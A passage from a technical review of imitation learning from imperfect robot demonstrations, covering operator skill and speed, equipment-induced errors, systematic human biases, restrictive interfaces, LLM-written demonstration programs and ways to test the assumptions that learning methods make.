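| Move a can, six operators | 86 | 100 | 63 |
| Nut task, one experienced operator | 79 | 84 | 50 |
| Nut task, six operators | 53 | 78 | 14 |

BCQ was the best of the three on mixtures of checkpoints and the worst on human data, even though it had reward information that imitation methods lack. In another test, one operator put the can in the right bin from 100 starting positions and threw it out of the bin from the same 100. BCQ succeeded 45% of the time, while BC-RNN, which copied both kinds of demonstration without seeing the reward, succeeded 70% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about WGAIL and LEOS-IL, which work differently from BCQ, but their best results also come from checkpoint mixtures.

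BC-RNN's advantage suggests another difference, which is that people may act on what happened earlier as well as what they see now, as Mandlekar and colleagues point out. An operator may turn the gripper because the last attempt slipped, so two different actions can be good in the same state. A method that scores single state-action pairs may then mistake one of them for an error.

Whether poor data do harm also depends on the learning algorithm. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the worse operators' 100 demonstrations of the nut task to the better operators' 100, the success rate of plain behavioral cloning fell from 59% to 47%, while that of BC-RNN improved.

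### Slow operators and clashing styles

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, measured how many demonstrations from RoboMimic's two worse operators are needed to match one from the two better operators. On the nut task, with the benchmark's limit of 25 seconds per attempt, the ratio was 1.55, so about 62 demonstrations from the worse pair match 40 from the better pair.

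Most of that difference comes from speed. The worse pair's demonstrations last 1.93 times as long on average, and policies trained on them are slow too. With 100 seconds per attempt, the ratio falls to 1.11. On the can task it falls only from 1.88 to 1.61, so slowness explains less of the difference there.

Pauses account for little of the extra length. When Guo and colleagues removed the steps in which the arm was almost still, the worse pair's nut demonstrations were still 1.81 times as long. One experienced operator and one inexperienced operator each paused for 5% of the time, but the inexperienced one lost or repeated a grasp in 24 of 50 demonstrations, and the experienced one in 6.

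Mixing the two pairs had a cost of its own. If every demonstration kept the value it has among its own kind, a dataset with a share *p* from the worse pair would need $k(p)$ times as many demonstrations as one from the better pair, where

$$\frac{1}{k(p)}=(1-p)+\frac{p}{k(1)}.$$

With $k(1)=1.55$, a half-and-half dataset should need 1.22 times as many demonstrations as a dataset from the better pair alone. It needed 13% more than that. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds per attempt, policies trained on the better pair succeeded 57% of the time, those trained on the worse pair 52%, and those trained on half of each only 47%. With 24 demonstrations, the mixed and worse-only policies did about equally well.

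Two groups' demonstrations can therefore each be more useful alone than together, so having mostly good data is not the only thing that matters. The same thing happened within the better pair of operators. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on one operator's data did better than policies trained on data from both, a difference that would raise a 30% success rate to about 44%. Guo and colleagues' results fit an earlier explanation, that operators who move at different speeds give the learner conflicting actions for the same situation.

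ILEED and LEOS-IL do not account for this kind of difference, because both assume that people differ only in how closely they follow one good policy. This may partly explain why ILEED's gains on the nut task disappeared when it learned from all six operators.

Guo and colleagues doubled datasets from the better pair of operators by adding demonstrations from the worse pair, and success rose in all four comparisons. But the worse pair's demonstrations take longer to record and each is less useful, so replacing the better operators with the worse ones would save money only if the worse ones earned less than a third as much per hour.

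Skill also changes with practice. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports that six operators handled between 180 and 400 items an hour at first and between 790 and 1,030 after five to seven weeks. VILD assigns each person a single expertise level, which would average over that change. The improvement gives some support to ranking demonstrations by date, as one version of T-REX does, at least for speed and for new operators. Fatigue may have the opposite effect within a long session.

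### Mistakes that the equipment causes

Maniformer draws on more than 200,000 hours of remote operation, but its findings about quality come from small controlled experiments, mostly with 30 trials per condition. These experiments show how equipment can make every operator prone to the same mistake.

Delay is one cause. If the video lags, the operator sees an overshoot only after it has happened, waits for the picture to catch up, and then corrects. In Maniformer's simulator test, adding 200 milliseconds of delay doubled the average time to reach a 2-centimetre target from about 13 seconds to 26. Another cause is a controller that moves one part of the robot at a time. Operators took 35.7 seconds to pick an item off the floor and put it on a table when they had to switch between base, waist, head and arms, but 16.7 seconds with separate controls for these parts.

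A policy trained on demonstrations with detours reproduced about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerkiness. This is roughly what we would expect if jerks vary between demonstrations and partly average out, while detours recur in the same form.

Errors that average to zero across a dataset may still harm the learner. The team added fixed errors to the recorded joint angles of a two-armed robot. When the errors were equal and opposite across the dataset, success in the most precise part of the task was 20%, compared with 63% for clean data. When a quarter of the data was clean and the rest had errors that did not cancel, success was 67%. A clean minority was therefore enough, even though the learner was not told which data was clean. These errors were in the recordings rather than in the demonstrators' behaviour, so bad habits might be harder to overcome.

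Sometimes an operator acts correctly on information that the recording lacks, so the action looks like a mistake. In another experiment, the robot had to pick up a block with the nearer hand, but the block lay outside its cameras' initial view. The operator stood in the room, could see the block, and always knew which hand to use. A policy trained on those demonstrations chose the correct hand 50% of the time, no better than chance. A policy trained on demonstrations in which the operator first made the robot lean over and look chose correctly every time.

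The learner has only the camera images, in which the operator in the room seems to choose hands at random. ILEED would give that operator an expertise level of about zero in the opening state, and DemInf would rate the choice of hand as unpredictable. A rule that rewards short paths would even rank these demonstrations above the better ones, because leaning over to look takes time.

Predictable behaviour can also be a problem. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that a policy trained on unfiltered demonstrations for a two-armed robot idled, or got stuck making tiny movements, in 84.9% of its failures. Its predicted actions varied about one sixth as much while it idled as at other times. Filtering small movements out of the data and using longer uninterrupted sequences of actions cut the share of failures with idling to 3.5%, but could lower overall performance,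 evidently because some pauses are part of doing the task well.

Large public datasets may contain fewer of these faults than raw recordings, because people have already removed them. *RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu et al., 2025) describes how inspectors checked 310,000 two-armed demonstrations for twelve kinds of defect, including second attempts at a grasp, collisions before a grasp, detours, excessive speed and objects knocked out of place. The team discarded or re-recorded the faulty demonstrations and used the inspectors' notes to find recurring causes. For example, repeated collisions before a grasp pointed to a badly aligned gripper.

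### How repeated mistakes mislead a noise model

People also have biases that equipment doesn't cause. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who hold false beliefs or who plan one thing and then do another. In the paper's experiment, human observers also explained choices by such biases instead of assuming that everyone does what they prefer.

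A learner that allows only for random noise does not account for an operator who makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a hasty finish to a job is worth 6 and a careful one is worth 10 but takes one step longer. The operator divides the value of each finish by one plus the number of steps left to reach it. Three steps before the hasty finish, that finish seems worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the careful one 10/5 = 2, so the operator intends to be careful. At the last moment, the hasty finish seems worth 6 and the careful one 10/2 = 5, so the operator finishes hastily.

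A Boltzmann-rational learner with β = 1 may begin 99% sure that the careful finish is better by 4, with a 1% chance that it is worse by 4. Each hasty finish multiplies the odds in favour of haste by $e^4$, or about 55. After one, the odds are still 1.8 to 1 in favour of the careful finish, which is in fact better. After two, they are 30 to 1 against it. Under the model, random errors of this size occur less than 2% of the time and seldom repeat, so the learner interprets the repeated haste as a preference.

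False beliefs have a similar effect. If an operator wrongly thinks a drawer is locked and always uses a shelf instead, a learner that assumes the operator knows the drawer is unlocked will infer that the operator dislikes the drawer.

Systematic biases did little harm in Shah and colleagues' grid experiment, but the biased agents there mostly ended up in the right place, whereas the hasty operator gets the wrong result every time.

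### Skilled people with restrictive interfaces

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, distinguish poor skill from a restrictive interface. Their operators used a joystick that moved a robot arm along one axis at a time, so even a perfect operator had to move it in segments, although the arm can move along all its axes at once. They call this problem *Learning from Constrained Demonstrations* and assume that the operator reaches the right goal and does as well as the interface allows.

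Methods such as 2IWIL, RIL-Co and LEOS-IL try to recover an expert's policy from the data. Here, no one made a smooth diagonal movement, so the data contains no near-optimal behavior to recover, and better weights could only select the best of the slow demonstrations. A trusted set recorded with the same joystick would also lack smooth diagonal movements.

Li and colleagues therefore ignore the actions and learn how close each state is to the goal. In a demonstration of *T* steps, the state at step *t* gets the value $\delta^{T-t}$, where δ is slightly below 1, and the learner's reward is the increase in this value from one step to the next. An earlier method of this kind gave values near zero to states that no demonstrator visited, which discouraged shortcuts. Their method, LfCD-GRIP, fills in those values from the learner's own attempts. It looks for two states whose values the network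 predicts with confidence, which it estimates to be *m* and *n* steps from the goal. If the learner took *L* steps to get from one to the other, the state it reached after *j* of those steps gets the value

$$\delta^{\,m-(m-n)\,j/L}.$$

Suppose the learner takes a 10-step shortcut from a state 40 steps from the goal to one 10 steps from it. The state halfway along the shortcut counts as 25 steps from the goal. With δ = 0.95, the learner earns a total of 0.47 in 10 steps on the shortcut, but needs 30 steps to earn the same amount on the demonstrated route.

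On a real robot arm, a cloned policy took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object, and LfCD-GRIP took 12. In a simulated maze where the demonstrator could accelerate only gently, LfCD-GRIP always reached the goal, while GAIL reached it 69% of the time and behavioural cloning 12%. SSRR, the noise-based method, failed to learn a successful policy from constrained demonstrations. One likely reason is that adding noise to a slow policy produces examples of clumsier movement but not of faster movement.

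LfCD-GRIP needs a task with a clear goal state, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and the learner has to practise the task. The method also rewards speed, so it would favour a shortcut even if it meant scraping a shelf.

The robot's body can be just as restrictive. *HRDexDB* (2026), a dataset of grasps by people and robots, includes robot hands whose thumbs have limited movement. Even experienced operators found some pinch grasps hard to reproduce with these hands. Practice reduces errors caused by poor skill, but not errors caused by the hand's limited movement.

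### Demonstrations written by language models

A language model can now supply demonstrations without a person controlling the agent. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write rule-based programs for small grid puzzles, such as fetching a key, unlocking a door and picking up a box. They can then run a program to generate as many demonstrations as they want.

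Some programs walked in circles or alternated between the same few actions. Others left out a step or did the steps in the wrong order. These are extreme structured errors, because a fixed rule gives the same action whenever the program receives the same observation. A hundred runs of one program are therefore much more like data from one demonstrator than from a hundred, and averaging them will not remove a faulty rule. Several programs from the same model may also contain the same mistake about the task, though Kadkol and Wong did not test this.

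Human judgement influenced the demonstrations. Kadkol and Wong watched each program run and described its failures to the model, about six times for the hardest puzzle. Their learner also received the puzzle's true reward, which an imitation learner does not.

Kadkol and Wong's controlled tests used a different kind of error from the one they had observed. They replaced one or two skills in a working program with random actions. Random actions at the key or the door barely lowered the program's return, which stayed at about 0.88, but random actions on the way to the box cut it to about 0.2. With one skill replaced, the learner eventually reached about 0.9 in most cases. In a separate test, they hand-wrote a program that could not put the steps in order. A learner that started from its demonstrations levelled off near 0.1 on the puzzle with the key, door and box. The two tests differed in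 too many ways to compare directly, but only the second used errors like those the model made.

### Which assumptions fit, and how to check them

The assumption that **most demonstrations are good** is plausible for data that someone has already inspected, but much less so for raw attempts. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), an operator who had occasionally used virtual reality had to guide a robot to a goal within five seconds without touching anything. Only 10 of 230 attempts met the standard. When the operator could leave out the precise final approach, 10 of 77 did. Whether the assumption holds also depends on what counts as good. All six RoboMimic operators completed the nut task, but only two had much experience.

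A user can check this assumption by watching a random sample. If 40 of 50 recordings are good, the true share is probably between 67% and 89%. This takes a little oracle supervision and also gives an estimate of α, which several methods need. The estimate needs to weight recordings by length because the methods count state-action pairs. Some faults will escape notice because, as *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* points out, even experts can find it hard to tell which demonstrations are unreliable. For example, a person may successfully pick up a spoon by the edge of its head, but a robot that copies this grip may drop it.

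The assumption that **noise makes behaviour worse** probably holds for a clone that does the task fairly well, but it is doubtful for one that idles, since noise might get it moving. Kadkol and Wong's results also show that noise can be almost harmless at one stage and ruinous at another. Checking the assumption requires running the clone at several noise levels and judging the results, which is quick in a simulator but slow on a real robot.

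The assumption that **errors are independent** fits the human evidence worst, at least when everyone uses the same equipment, because delay, awkward controls and missing camera views affect all operators alike. One operator can partially check for this by recording the same task with a different interface. If a detour disappears, the first interface caused it. If it remains, it may be the operator's habit, or the task may require it. An operator can also check for missing information by trying the task using only the recorded camera views.

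**The data records who gave each demonstration.** A team can meet this assumption by logging names, and it should log the date, robot and interface too. It is harder to ensure that people differ mainly in quality, which is also assumed. Training a separate policy on each person's data can show whether their styles conflict, if there is enough data and someone can judge the results.

Organisations with experienced operators can often supply a trusted set of demonstrations. The main question is whether the interface allowed those operators to show good behaviour. Users can check this by comparing what the robot can do with what the controls permit.

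**Knowledge of the task can replace labels.** This fits the human data better than the others, because slowness, detours and dropped objects are easy to describe. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that ready-made tools check recordings for idle time, poor images and jerky motion. Qin and colleagues showed that retries are also a usable signal. In the *RoboGrade* (2026) benchmark, 32% of about 2,300 robot recordings contained at least one retry, but retries may not be this common in ordinary data because the benchmark draws partly on collections of failures.

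Any such rule still needs a check against deliberate exceptions, such as leaning over to look. Scoring a policy at several time limits, as Guo and colleagues did, is an easy way to tell whether it is slow or wrong.

Harm can also go unnoticed in successful demonstrations. In the Maniformer experiments, operators using a stiffly controlled arm opened a door in 83% of trials, but the peak force in a typical recording was 120 newtons, compared with 35 for an arm that yielded to contact. This is close to the shortcut that damages the equipment later. A camera might record much the same movement in both cases, so the difference would be visible only to someone who also recorded force.

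Nearly all of this evidence concerns robot arms, and much of it comes from the same six RoboMimic operators. It covers operators' trouble with equipment far better than their mistaken beliefs about the task. To test directly whether operators' mistakes are independent, researchers could have many operators start from the same states, on different equipment, and count how often they make the same mistake.
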